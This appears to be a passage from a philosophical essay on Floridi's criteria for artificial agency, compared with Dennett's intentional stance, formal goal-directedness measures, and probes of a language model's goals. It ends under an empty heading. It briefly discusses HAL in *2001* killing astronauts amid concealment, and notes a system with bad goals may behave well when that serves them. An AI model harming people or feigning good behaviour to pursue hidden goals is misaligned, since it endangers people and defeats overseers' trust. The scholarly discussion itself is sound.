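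One safeguard would be to agree on the level before anything goes wrong, as Floridi requires for the tolerance in a threshold function, and to let the people the program affects propose observables. The supplier would still influence the choice, but it couldn't wait to see what harm it had to explain before deciding how to describe its product.

Johnson and Verdicchio want to redraw the boundary of the system as well as change the level. A level specifies which features of a system to observe, and Floridi's definition of a level doesn't determine where the system's boundary lies.

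### Reference frames in reinforcement learning

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about agency depends on four choices, one of which is where to draw the boundary. Their approach comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They don't cite Floridi, but they reach a similar conclusion.

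Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 philosophical definition of agency, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

They illustrate the boundary between an agent and its environment with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a learning program's random-number generator could count as part of the agent or as part of its environment.

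To judge whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer needs a model of causes. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues showed that whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. This is close to Floridi's treatment of autonomy, where adding an outside cause to the observables can make a change stop counting as internal.

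Goals are a problem because almost anything can be described as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. If every action in every situation earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that the system is pursuing that reward. To exclude such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Floridi avoids this problem by not requiring agents to have goals.

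The two theories are closest on adaptivity. An observer who counts any change of output as adaptation will call a program adaptive even if it always chooses the same action in the same situation, because its output changes when the situation does. An observer who looks at the program's whole mapping from situations to actions will say that it never changes. Abel and colleagues therefore make the frame include a decision about which changes of behaviour count as adaptation. Floridi's levels leave open what counts as a filter's rule, and a similar decision would settle that.

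They repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". This sounds like a concession to Floridi's critics, but they seem to mean that the system doesn't determine the choice. There could still be good reasons for choosing one frame over another. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and want further research to compare them. One candidate they mention is predictive or explanatory power, which resembles one of Floridi's own tests for levels.

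Their argument is informal, and they acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a proof. Their conclusion is also broader than some of the claims that support it. They conclude that the agency of *any* system is relative to a frame, but claim only that the choice of causal variables reverses the answer in some cases, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another.

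They then reason that agency must depend on the frame because it combines several properties that do. Agency does depend on the frame in the sense that nobody can judge the combination without judging its parts, but the answer could still be the same in every frame. A tin can that is as tall as it is wide looks round from above and square from the side, but it does not look both round and square from either position. Menace may be similar, since the best defence of its autonomy works only at a level where it is not adaptable. If so, both properties depend on the level, but Menace is not an agent at any of Floridi's three levels.

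The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where anyone who knows how two frames move relative to each other can convert a speed measured in one into a speed measured in the other. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100, for example, is moving at 105 relative to the track. Floridi's gradients convert observations in a comparable way, such as from a wavelength to a colour, but neither he nor Abel and colleagues provide a rule for converting a verdict about agency. Someone who knows that a filter is an agent at the user's level has to apply the criteria again to find out whether it is one at the designer's level.

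## The objection that the criteria admit trivial agents

A mail filter counts as an agent only at a level of abstraction that omits the threshold it has learnt. Much simpler things also have settings that a description can omit, so Floridi's criteria might admit thermostats, coats of paint and kitchen fittings. If they do, calling a program an agent gives people very little information about it.

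### Two verdicts on the thermostat

Floridi classifies thermostats in two different ways within a few pages of his 2013 book. In a table of the eight combinations of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which he judges from 30 seconds of video, he lists a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. He then describes a hospital thermostat that takes in the room temperature and patient data, and controls the heater. He calls it interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable.

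The verdicts disagree only about adaptability, and they don't strictly contradict each other because they are made at different levels of abstraction. Menace, too, was adaptable at one level and not at another. The level for the hospital device includes "the state of the device itself", so an observer at that level would see a new setting as a change of state rather than a change of rule.

But the table is right only if the video hides the thermostat's setting and still shows that its responses have changed. Suppose that a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees, somebody turns the dial to 21, and the heating comes on at 20. An observer who knew the temperature but couldn't see the dial would conclude that the rule had changed. A camera, however, can film the dial but not the temperature. In half a minute it might film a light coming on for no visible reason, which would make the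 thermostat look autonomous instead.

"Adaptable" in the table probably has its everyday sense, in which a thermostat adapts the heating to the weather. By Floridi's definitions, that is only interactivity. He would do better to keep the verdict on the hospital device and put the ordinary thermostat in the same row as the postbox. The vending machine with the hidden sales counter could then take the thermostat's old place.

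### A thermostat that sets its own criteria

Floridi then imagines a "futuristic thermostat" that has autonomy and can regulate its own criteria for operation, perhaps through software, and says that it would be an agent. The idea was no longer very futuristic by 2013, and his footnote cites a November 2011 newspaper review of the Nest, a household thermostat that learns from its owner's adjustments.

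Suppose the owner of such a thermostat turns it up to 20 degrees at six o'clock on several evenings, and it then starts doing this by itself. It is interactive because it responds to her and heats her house. It is autonomous, at least by the standard that admits an alarm clock, because it turns the heating on at six when nobody has touched it and the temperature hasn't changed. It is adaptable because her adjustments changed its rule.

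However, Floridi says that the futuristic thermostat is an agent "at such a LoA", apparently meaning the level he has just used for the hospital device. If the thermostat's state includes the schedule it has learnt, a new schedule is only a new state, and the thermostat isn't adaptable at that level. He needs a level that includes when the heating comes on but leaves out the schedule.

Still, this thermostat learns in much the same way as the mail filter, and anybody who accepts the filter as an agent should probably accept the thermostat too. Because the thermostat isn't a trivial case, the objection has to be made with simpler devices.

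### Paint that wears out

SmartPaint is simpler. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* cites a 2001 *New Scientist* report for it, and Floridi later presents it as an everyday object already modified into an agent, "at least in the laboratory". He counts it as an agent only at the middle of his three levels, where an observer can see its electrical properties and the vibrations beneath it but not how it works. But as he describes it, the paint only responds to the vibrations, which isn't adaptability.

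The paint can fit his description if it also wears out. Suppose that every lorry crossing a bridge causes the same vibration. The first lorry raises the paint's electrical resistance by 8 units, but after a hundred lorries the same vibration raises it by only 3. An observer who records resistance and vibrations will say that the vibrations have changed the paint's rule, so the paint is adaptable. Now add a model of the wear. If n is the number of earlier lorries, let

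rise in resistance = 8 − n/20

This rule gives 8 for the first lorry and 3 after a hundred, but the rule itself never changes. Only n changes at this level of abstraction, so the paint isn't adaptable.

The paint doesn't yet count as autonomous, because observers who record the vibrations can see what causes it to change. But suppose its resistance also drifts with the temperature. If the level of abstraction leaves out temperature, the resistance will change on a cold night with no traffic, and the paint will seem to change by itself.

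The paint is then an agent at the middle level but not at the other two, as Floridi wanted. It qualifies because it has two defects, which are that it does not always respond in the same way and that the weather affects it. A paint without these defects would not be an agent at that level.

### The knife strip

Floridi denies that his theory leads to agents everywhere. He says that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction, and that otherwise we might absurdly have to consider whether a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall is morally accountable. But he doesn't check the levels at which someone might describe the strip, and it seems to meet his criteria for agency at one of them.

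A cook might observe a magnetic knife strip at a level of abstraction that records only each knife's weight, whether it stays up, and any knocks to the strip. The strip and a knife pull on each other, so the strip is interactive by the standard that counts gravity between two bodies as interaction. When new, it holds a 400-gram cleaver. Then someone drops the strip, which weakens the magnet, and from then on it holds nothing heavier than 250 grams. An interaction has changed the rule for which knives it holds, so it is adaptable. One night a 240-gram knife falls when a door slams in the next flat. The cook's level of abstraction doesn't include slamming doors, so at that level the strip has changed state without responding to an interaction, which makes it autonomous. It meets all three criteria and is therefore an agent.

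A physicist who measured the magnet could say that the strip followed one rule throughout and only the magnet's strength changed. Someone who observed the beads in Menace could say the same of Menace, yet Floridi still counts it as an agent at the level that leaves the beads out. He also can't easily exclude the strip on the ground that its behaviour comes from its manufacturer. He doubts that an agent would fail to be a moral agent just because one could ascribe its behaviour to its designer at some level, since neuroscientists might one day use similar reasoning to show that no human being is a moral agent either.

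His better defence is that people always choose a level for a reason and must justify that reason. This would rule out a level that someone invented only as a counterexample to the theory. But the cook has a good reason for her level, because she wants to know which knives are safe to hang, and if she has a toddler, that reason is also a moral one.

### Hiding a variable

The paint and the strip pass by the same method, which works for many other devices. Let x be the part of a device's state that observers can see, i its input, and k a variable that they leave out. Suppose that the device always works like this, where x′ and k′ are the next values of x and k:

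x′ = f(x, i, k)

k′ = g(k, i)

The functions f and g never change. For any fixed value of k, observers see a rule that takes x and i to x′. If an input changes k and the new value produces a different rule, observers see an interaction change the device's transition rule, so the device is adaptable at that level. To make it autonomous, the describer also leaves out something that changes x, such as a draught or a clock.

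For the knife strip, k is the strength of the magnet, and for the paint it is the wear. For a thermostat, k can be the position of the dial, if observers record that somebody touched the dial but not where she left it. This case is the most awkward for Floridi because it has the same form as the mail filter. In both, the user does something that raises a number the observers can't see, and the device then treats later cases differently. If the thermostat also has a mechanical timer that turns the heating on at six, and the description leaves the timer out, the thermostat qualifies as an agent.

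As Floridi words them, the criteria don't generally prevent someone from describing a trivial object in a way that makes it count as an agent. Nearly everything is interactive. Adaptability excludes a thermostat that the factory has sealed at 20 degrees, but it doesn't exclude devices whose past affects how they respond, and wear has this effect on most real objects. Autonomy excludes very little if the description can leave out outside causes.

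The fix suggested earlier for the autonomy criterion would help. It counts a change as internal only if the change still looks internal after observers take the relevant outside influences into account.

| Device | Hidden variable | Why it seems to act by itself | Autonomous after the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife strip | Strength of the magnet | A door slams next door | No |
| SmartPaint that wears | Amount of wear | The night is cold | No |
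| Thermostat with a dial and a timer | Position of the dial | The timer reaches six o'clock | Yes |
| Learning thermostat | Learnt schedule | The schedule reaches six o'clock | Yes |

The repair excludes the strip and the paint but doesn't distinguish between the two thermostats. Floridi could distinguish them by developing his remark that an adaptable agent seems to be learning its own mode of operation. An owner who turns a dial to 21 gives the thermostat its new rule, but when a user moves one message out of spam, the filter has to derive a rule for the rest. If learning also means getting better at something, there would be a second reason to exclude the weakened magnet. But "better" requires a standard. The obvious one is the device's goal, and Floridi's criteria don't mention goals.

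Figà-Talamanca would exclude all of these devices. An octopus's severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours, and he grants that tentacles meet the three criteria, but he denies that they are agents. In his view, a tentacle's behaviour makes sense only in relation to the whole octopus, and an AI system's behaviour only in relation to its users or the wider system around it. He calls such systems "scaffolds", parts of the surroundings that an agent can use and modify for a purpose. His view seems right for thermostats, which heat rooms because people want to be warm. But it excludes the mail filter for the same reason, so Floridi could not adopt it without giving up his main everyday example.

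### Too many agents, or too many moral agents

Someone who accepts calling a thermostat an agent may still object to calling it a moral agent. Broad definitions of "agent" are normal in computing, and Floridi and Sanders's is strict by comparison. Figà-Talamanca quotes one from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, which covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. An ordinary thermostat easily meets that definition, and this doesn't seem to have caused any confusion.

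"Moral", however, has its ordinary meaning wherever it appears. Floridi's principle requires only that an agent be able to cause good or evil, so it excludes few everyday devices. Most devices are used near people and can therefore hurt someone. A faulty thermostat can let a frail person become dangerously cold, and a falling knife can injure a child.

As Floridi words it in his 2013 book, the principle excludes even fewer agents, because any rise in entropy counts as evil and everything that exists has some slight worth. Suppose a draughts program learns from its games, meets the three criteria, and overwrites an old saved game with a new one. Destroying the old file is a very small evil, so the program counts as a moral agent. Yet Floridi says in the same chapter that many artificial agents are not moral agents, and it is hard to think of one that could never damage or improve anything.

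Floridi could return to the 2001 definition, which limited "evil" to severe and unnecessary damage to a patient's welfare. That would normally exclude the draughts program but not the thermostat or the knife strip, so a stricter definition of harm can't make up for loose criteria of agency.

### What the wider class is for

Floridi can reply that he meant the notion to be thin, since he calls his principle "a very minimalist option" and reserves the demanding conditions for responsibility. If "moral agent" means only something that learns and can cause good or harm, then calling a thermostat a moral agent does not imply that it is to blame for anything. People may decide to monitor or repair it, as they would without the label.

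This makes the label harmless, but it also raises the question of why anyone should want it. Floridi raises this himself as a final objection and answers with a list of advantages. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* names two: people can discuss the morality of animals without first showing that animals have free will, emotions or mental states, and they can treat organisations as moral agents. It says the primary "cost" (its quotation marks) is having to admit artificial agents to the class of moral agents. Floridi later adds that ethics can rely on accountability and censure instead of reward and punishment, and that people can tell an agent how to behave even if it isn't responsible. He also expects the numbers of moral agents and moral patients to be better balanced, and people to stop searching for a responsible individual whenever something goes wrong.

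Some of these advantages don't depend on how many devices count as moral agents. A rescue dog, for example, can be a moral agent whether or not a thermostat is one. The better balance is a less convincing advantage, because the new agents can't answer for anything. If a household acquires forty of these small agents, its human members still have as much to look after as before.

Ending the search for a responsible individual works only if the class of artificial moral agents is fairly narrow. When a knife falls on a child, people ought to ask who mounted the knife strip above the place where she plays. If the strip counts as the accountable source, they have an excuse to stop before they find that person. Floridi has in mind programs that have changed so much through use that the search might find nobody. Stopping may be reasonable for those programs, but criteria that also admit the strip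 don't show when to stop. Floridi doesn't list this problem among the drawbacks.

### Replacing the question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding somebody responsible, instead of asking which machines are moral agents. They review the debate between a "standard" view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and a "functionalist" view, which requires only certain kinds of behaviour and which they say Floridi and Sanders have advocated most clearly. They find this debate conceptually confused and "practically inert".

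Behdadi and Munthe read Floridi and Sanders as requiring goals or goal-directed behaviour. Floridi deliberately omits this requirement, which would exclude the knife strip. Behdadi and Munthe do see an advantage in separating accountability from responsibility, because doing so treats a machine's bad behaviour as more than a misfortune or a technical error. But it also means that sometimes nobody is responsible for a wrong, which is known as a "responsibility gap".

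Some philosophers would fill the gap by dividing responsibility among designers, users, investors and others, if these people agree to take it on. If nobody agrees, the gap remains. Behdadi and Munthe suggest asking how the parties *ought* to divide responsibility, whether voluntarily or because a state or regulator makes them.

A hospital considering a learning thermostat must answer practical questions of this kind, such as whether the thermostat may cool a ward at night without a nurse's approval, who receives the alarm, and who pays if a patient falls ill. It can answer these without deciding whether the thermostat is an agent. It would probably supervise a learning thermostat more closely than one with a dial, because staff will find the learning one harder to predict. The knife strip needs only an occasional check that it still holds. Adaptability still matters here, but as a reason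 for supervision, and how much it matters can depend on how much a device changes.

Behdadi and Munthe also argue that if the aim is to ascribe moral agency in a way that has good results, it is better to include some things that aren't moral agents than to exclude some that are. This argument for generous criteria is persuasive when there is real doubt about a machine. But there is no such doubt about a magnetic strip, and including it does harm if its manufacturer can then blame the strip when a customer complains.

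Behdadi and Munthe's proposal doesn't entirely remove the older question. Before people decide whether to blame a machine or expect an apology from it, they need some idea of whether it could understand blame or mean an apology, which is much of what the standard view was about. Behdadi and Munthe say that their approach faces a "demarcation problem" that needs more analysis. But nobody expects an apology from a thermostat, so the hospital can decide who receives the alarm without settling that question.

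## Levels of abstraction compared with Dennett's intentional stance

People often say that a thermostat "wants" to keep a room at 20 degrees. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) built a theory on this way of speaking. He called something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Like Floridi's agents, intentional systems depend on a point of view. Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it.

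### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can adopt any of three "stances".

| Stance | What the player assumes | How the player predicts the move | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The laws of nature and the machine's actual physical state | By tracing the effects of the input through the circuits until the machine prints a move | When the player has the physical facts wrong, or can't finish the calculation |
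| Design | Every part works as designed, including the program | By following the program's instructions | When the machine breaks down |
| Intentional | The design is also the best one for the machine's goals | By working out the best move, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has | When the program has a weakness, or the player misjudges its goals or information |

The physical stance would work in principle, but a computer has too many variables for anyone to use this stance during a game. People save it for breakdowns, which only the physical stance can predict, such as when a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in. The design stance has several grades because the player can treat strategy generators, multipliers or transistors as the smallest working parts. Dennett called these grades "levels of abstraction" 33 years before Floridi and Sanders's paper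 on artificial agents.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, leaving only the intentional stance. Most people can't use it to predict a modern program's exact move, because they can't find the best move themselves. They can still predict that the program won't give away its queen for nothing, and that it will win.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person might adopt the intentional stance to play against a computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it. He did not claim that the computer *really* has beliefs. People could call these beliefs "Intentional whatnots" without changing their predictions.

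### Real patterns

Dennett argues that the computer's beliefs are more than mere interpretation, even if it has them only in relation to somebody's strategy, because people who choose to adopt the intentional stance don't decide whether it works. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined Martians who could predict all human movements from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

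His paper "Real Patterns" (1991) made the reply more exact. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose that a row of 1,000 squares alternates between ten black and ten white, except that ten squares are the wrong colour. A complete list takes one bit per square, or 1,000 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one square in 1,000, so listing the exceptions takes 100 bits, and stating the rule adds only a few more. This description is much shorter than the complete list, so the pattern is real despite the exceptions. In the same way, "it protects its queen" can summarise thousands of a chess program's moves even if the program sometimes blunders.

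This answers the charge that any interpretation is acceptable, but it doesn't single out one as correct. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. Floridi takes a similar position on levels of abstraction.

Dung uses Dennett's idea for the lowest grade of goal-directedness, which he takes to consist in objective patterns of behaviour. On his account, a chess program can have the goal of capturing a queen, but a pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking any state and ascribing goals to it wouldn't help predict its behaviour. His verdict on the calculator is open to doubt, because someone who keys in 37 × 43 can predict that it will display 1,591 by assuming that it will multiply correctly, which is much easier than following its circuits.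 But the same prediction follows from the design stance, since the calculator's makers designed it to multiply. The intentional and design stances are hard to tell apart for devices this simple.

### Whether the stances form a gradient

The chess computer poses a problem for Floridi's suggestion that Dennett's stances could be written as a gradient. A gradient's consistency condition requires that the lower level not permit anything the higher level rules out. Suppose the program looks four moves ahead and takes a pawn, which will lose it its queen on the fifth. The program must take the pawn at the design level, but cannot take it at the intentional level, where the computer makes the best move. The condition fails in the same way between the physical and design levels when the computer breaks down.

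A defender of the gradient could say that taking the pawn was reasonable because the computer didn't know what would happen on the fifth move. Dennett notes that when somebody acts unexpectedly, people first suppose that he hadn't heard or seen something, and question his rationality only later. But if the predictor may always adjust the information afterwards, the intentional level no longer rules anything out. The gradient could instead cover only the cases in which the machine works and plays well, but then it would leave out the cases that make people switch stances. Dennett's levels agree most of the time, but Floridi's definition doesn't allow exceptions.

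Floridi's complaint that Dennett hides what he assumes to exist seems unfair, because Dennett wrote that the decision to adopt the intentional stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". Dennett does assume a lot about how well the system's design suits its goals, but he says openly that the method depends on this assumption. For example, he would ascribe beliefs and desires to the inhabitants of a distant planet because natural selection had probably fitted them to their surroundings.

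### Beliefs and desires, or changes of state

The two theories classify some things differently. Dennett's chess computer need not be an agent by Floridi's criteria, because it waits for its opponent and may never change its rules. The magnetic knife strip can pass Floridi's tests, but nobody would predict its behavior better by supposing that it wanted to hold knives.

They also differ on what happens when somebody learns how a machine works. Once an observer can see the beads in Menace, Floridi no longer counts it as adaptable. On Dennett's theory, a well-trained Menace still shows the pattern of something that tries not to lose, and an opponent can still predict it that way after reading the operator's instructions. An untrained Menace moves at random and shows hardly any such pattern, so Dennett's theory naturally explains what Menace gains from training.

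Floridi ranks levels by several purposes, including prediction, whereas for Dennett prediction and explanation are enough to justify the ascription. This makes Dennett's claims easier to check. A vendor may say that its filter "wants" to protect users, but others can test whether that description helps them predict which messages the filter will discard.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems should be at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. This is more cautious than Dennett's 1971 definition, which counts a system as an intentional system if people can predict its behavior through such ascriptions, with no further fact to establish.

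### Agents, devices and thermostats

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain that it is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Floridi excludes the ordinary thermostat from the class of agents on different grounds, because it fails his tests of autonomy and adaptability.

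AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in Go and can play well without searching ahead, is a clearer case for the intentional stance. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the intentional description, "it wants to win", is very short. But by Floridi's criteria, the network would not be an agent once its training had ended, because its rule for choosing moves would no longer change.

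Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer watches an object move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the object is a device, its next move depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move. There are six kinds of cell that could be in front and four possible last moves, so a device is a rule that covers 24 situations. If the object is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both explanations allow for some departures, and each gives the observed moves a probability. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

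P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device))

The experimenters tried several paths. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the lower score marks the better explanation.

| What the object did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
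| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92% probable) |

In the second row, the gap is 6.85, so the odds that the object is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. In the terms of "Real Patterns", naming the goal shortens the description by about ten bits.

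The calculation also helps with the worry that a predictor can defend any ascription by adjusting it afterwards. One object went towards a balloon, then turned away and went to another. The agent explanation scored 92.14 if the object had to keep the same goal, which was worse than the device explanation's 64.49, but 30.30 if its goal could change (lower scores are better). Each change of goal makes the explanation less probable, so an observer can't explain just any path by adding more changes.

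The verdicts still depend on which explanations the observer considers. The random walk is classified as a device only because the observer has no third option, and neither explanation fits it well. "It wants to avoid walls" was not among the four goals, and including it might have narrowed the gap in the fourth row. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective. Somebody has to choose the possible goals, much as somebody has to choose Floridi's observables. But once the goals are chosen, their method can compare different kinds of description, which Floridi's criteria can't do.

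### Goals compared with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the device with pure chance, and measured how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Dennett had pointed out that anybody who sees a mouse between a cat and some cheese knows which way it will go. In the 2024 paper, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal also gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the mouse's score is

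(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure doesn't distinguish behaviour that promotes the goal from behaviour that defeats it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

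A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one would also score 0.69, so by this measure it is as goal-directed as the perfect mouse. It would probably have done less well on the 2018 test, which also checks whether a simple rule would predict its behaviour just as well. Two formal versions of Dennett's idea can therefore give different results for the thermostat, his own borderline case.

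Others doubt that a test should try to separate agents from non-agents at all. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theory of agency should not ignore thermostats even if they lack some important property. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It questions whether testing if behaviour is optimal for some task can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

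### Looking inside the system

These tests use only behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that this isn't enough. A system may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability, and a system with bad goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals.

The experimenters tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, so it seemed to respond to the task rather than to the grid's orientation. When the path led through a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves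 were towards the key.

An observer might explain the move by saying that the model wanted the key, or that it wrongly expected a door. Dennett acknowledged that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, so an observer can often explain the same move by changing either. Arghal and colleagues also used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a larger model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. In principle, a probe might also show whether a model represented a door that wasn't there.

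Arghal and colleagues treat the internal evidence as support for attributing a goal to the model, whereas Floridi treated opening Menace's boxes as counting against its agency. Arghal and colleagues' approach seems more sensible. Finding a map inside the model is a reason to be more confident that it was heading for the goal, and it would be odd to conclude from the map that the model was not an agent.

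*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes criteria for when the intentional stance is worth adopting towards agents built from language models. To be ascribed beliefs, an agent must manage its context and interaction history well. To be ascribed desires, it must readily revise what it is doing within a session. The condition for desires resembles Floridi's adaptability but is probably easier to meet, since a chess computer can revise its plan at every move without changing its rules.

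### Who is to blame when HAL kills

A high score on any of these tests would not make a system open to blame. Dennett said in 1971 that people can treat a computer as an intentional system whether or not it belongs to the community of moral agents. He took up the moral question in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), an essay on HAL, the computer that kills four astronauts in *2001*. A 2020 reprint is titled *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

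Dennett's essay opens with a robot arm in a Japanese factory that pushed a repairman against a milling machine in 1981 and killed him. Dennett thinks a Philadelphia newspaper reported the accident because people imagined that a robot might have evil intentions. In Anglo-American law, murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of purposes, beliefs or negligence and doesn't require remorse or any other emotion. Dennett says many computer programs already have simple purposes and beliefs.

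Dennett's main example is Deep Blue. He says that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov in the first game of the 1996 match, because it found the winning moves. Floridi and Sanders give the programmers only indirect responsibility because the program learns, but Dennett's argument doesn't depend on learning, so it would apply equally to a program with fixed rules.

But Dennett doesn't consider Deep Blue morally responsible. Its world is only a chessboard, where it can't consider cheating. To be responsible, it would have to be a "higher-order" intentional system, with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. (In a 1996 draft of the essay, he credits this condition to a paper he wrote in 1976.) Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but this is a fixed feature of its design, and it can't examine or criticise its own methods. Dennett also thinks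 a moral agent needs a "modicum" of understanding of human life, but no more than that, since many people are responsible despite being bad at imagining how others feel.

HAL comes much closer. It notices that a situation is new, complains of suspicions it can't put out of its mind, and says it is enthusiastic about the mission, which may or may not be sincere. Dennett therefore asks whether HAL has an excuse, such as insanity.

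Floridi holds that HAL is accountable but not responsible, which seems to class HAL with the syringe, which nobody could sensibly blame. Dennett's questions treat HAL like the human defendant, because only something that could have been guilty needs an excuse. Dennett seems closer to the story here. Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes HAL as conscious and torn between truth and concealment, so HAL seems to have the kind of intentional states that Floridi requires for responsibility. Anyone who calls HAL "not responsible" needs a reason to discount this evidence, whereas there is no such evidence for a mail filter.

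Dennett's theory also threatens Floridi's argument that intentional states are too hard to observe to matter for moral agency. If having a purpose consists in a pattern of behaviour, observers can look for it. But blame then seems to depend on how convenient a description is, which is a problem for Dennett. "Real Patterns" removes some of this worry, because a prosecutor can't create a pattern by wanting one. But if two patterns fitted a defendant's behaviour equally well, and no further fact settled which was right, a court could not find out whether he had meant to kill.

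The theories differ less over the factory robot, which neither Dennett nor Floridi would blame. If it had learnt the fatal movement from experience and met the other two criteria, Floridi would call it accountable for the death. Dennett has no such intermediate category, so he would have to call the death an accident, even if the engineers found it useful to say the arm had been "trying" to clear its path. On either view, the factory would have to retrain the arm or disconnect it.

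## Large language models as agency without intelligence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People often take Dennett's intentional stance towards them, saying that a model "thinks" a question is about tax or "wants" to please them. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) accepts that these systems act successfully but says that they "do not think, reason or understand". In his view, people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent, and have made a kind of agency that earlier cultures knew only in nature or attributed to gods and spirits.

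### The argument of 2023

Floridi's argument has three steps.

1. Language models act successfully, since they produce texts that readers often can't distinguish from human ones.
2. They do this by working statistically on the form of texts and not on their meaning, so they understand nothing.
3. Successful action therefore doesn't require understanding or intelligence.

For step 1, Floridi asked ChatGPT to summarise Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and judged the result better than a mediocre student's. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", which he thinks is only partly right because the models recombine their material in new ways. He compares them instead to lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and write a coherent essay without having understood much. But such students aren't unintelligent, so the comparison suggests that the models lack understanding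 of the subject more than they lack intelligence.

Step 2 rests partly on mistakes. When Floridi asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it gave what he calls a "kindly idiotic" answer. He adds that language models invent references, miss trivial inferences and struggle with simple mathematics. But mistakes are weak evidence by themselves, because intelligent people make them too. For example, Floridi criticises the summary for calling Dante's poem an epic, and says that it is a tragedy, "as Dante himself suggested". Dante called it a comedy, but this mistake is little reason to think that Floridi doesn't understand Dante.

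The rest of the support for step 2 comes from how the models work, but Floridi seems to change levels of abstraction here without saying so. He leaves out the code when he judges whether closed software is an agent, but he looks at the mechanism when he judges whether a language model is intelligent, and finds only statistics. A similarly detailed description of a brain would mention cells and chemicals but not meanings. Floridi says that neuroscience has only begun to explore how people handle meaning, so he can't yet compare the two mechanisms at the same level.

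He also contrasts language models with a sea wave, which makes a difference to its surroundings but can't "learn" (his quotation marks) to make a different or better one. He credits his colleague Vincent Wang with observing that ChatGPT outperformed its predecessor GPT-3 through reinforcement learning. The wave replaces the earthquake in his earlier work, and adaptability is now the only thing that separates it from an agent.

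### Later versions of the claim

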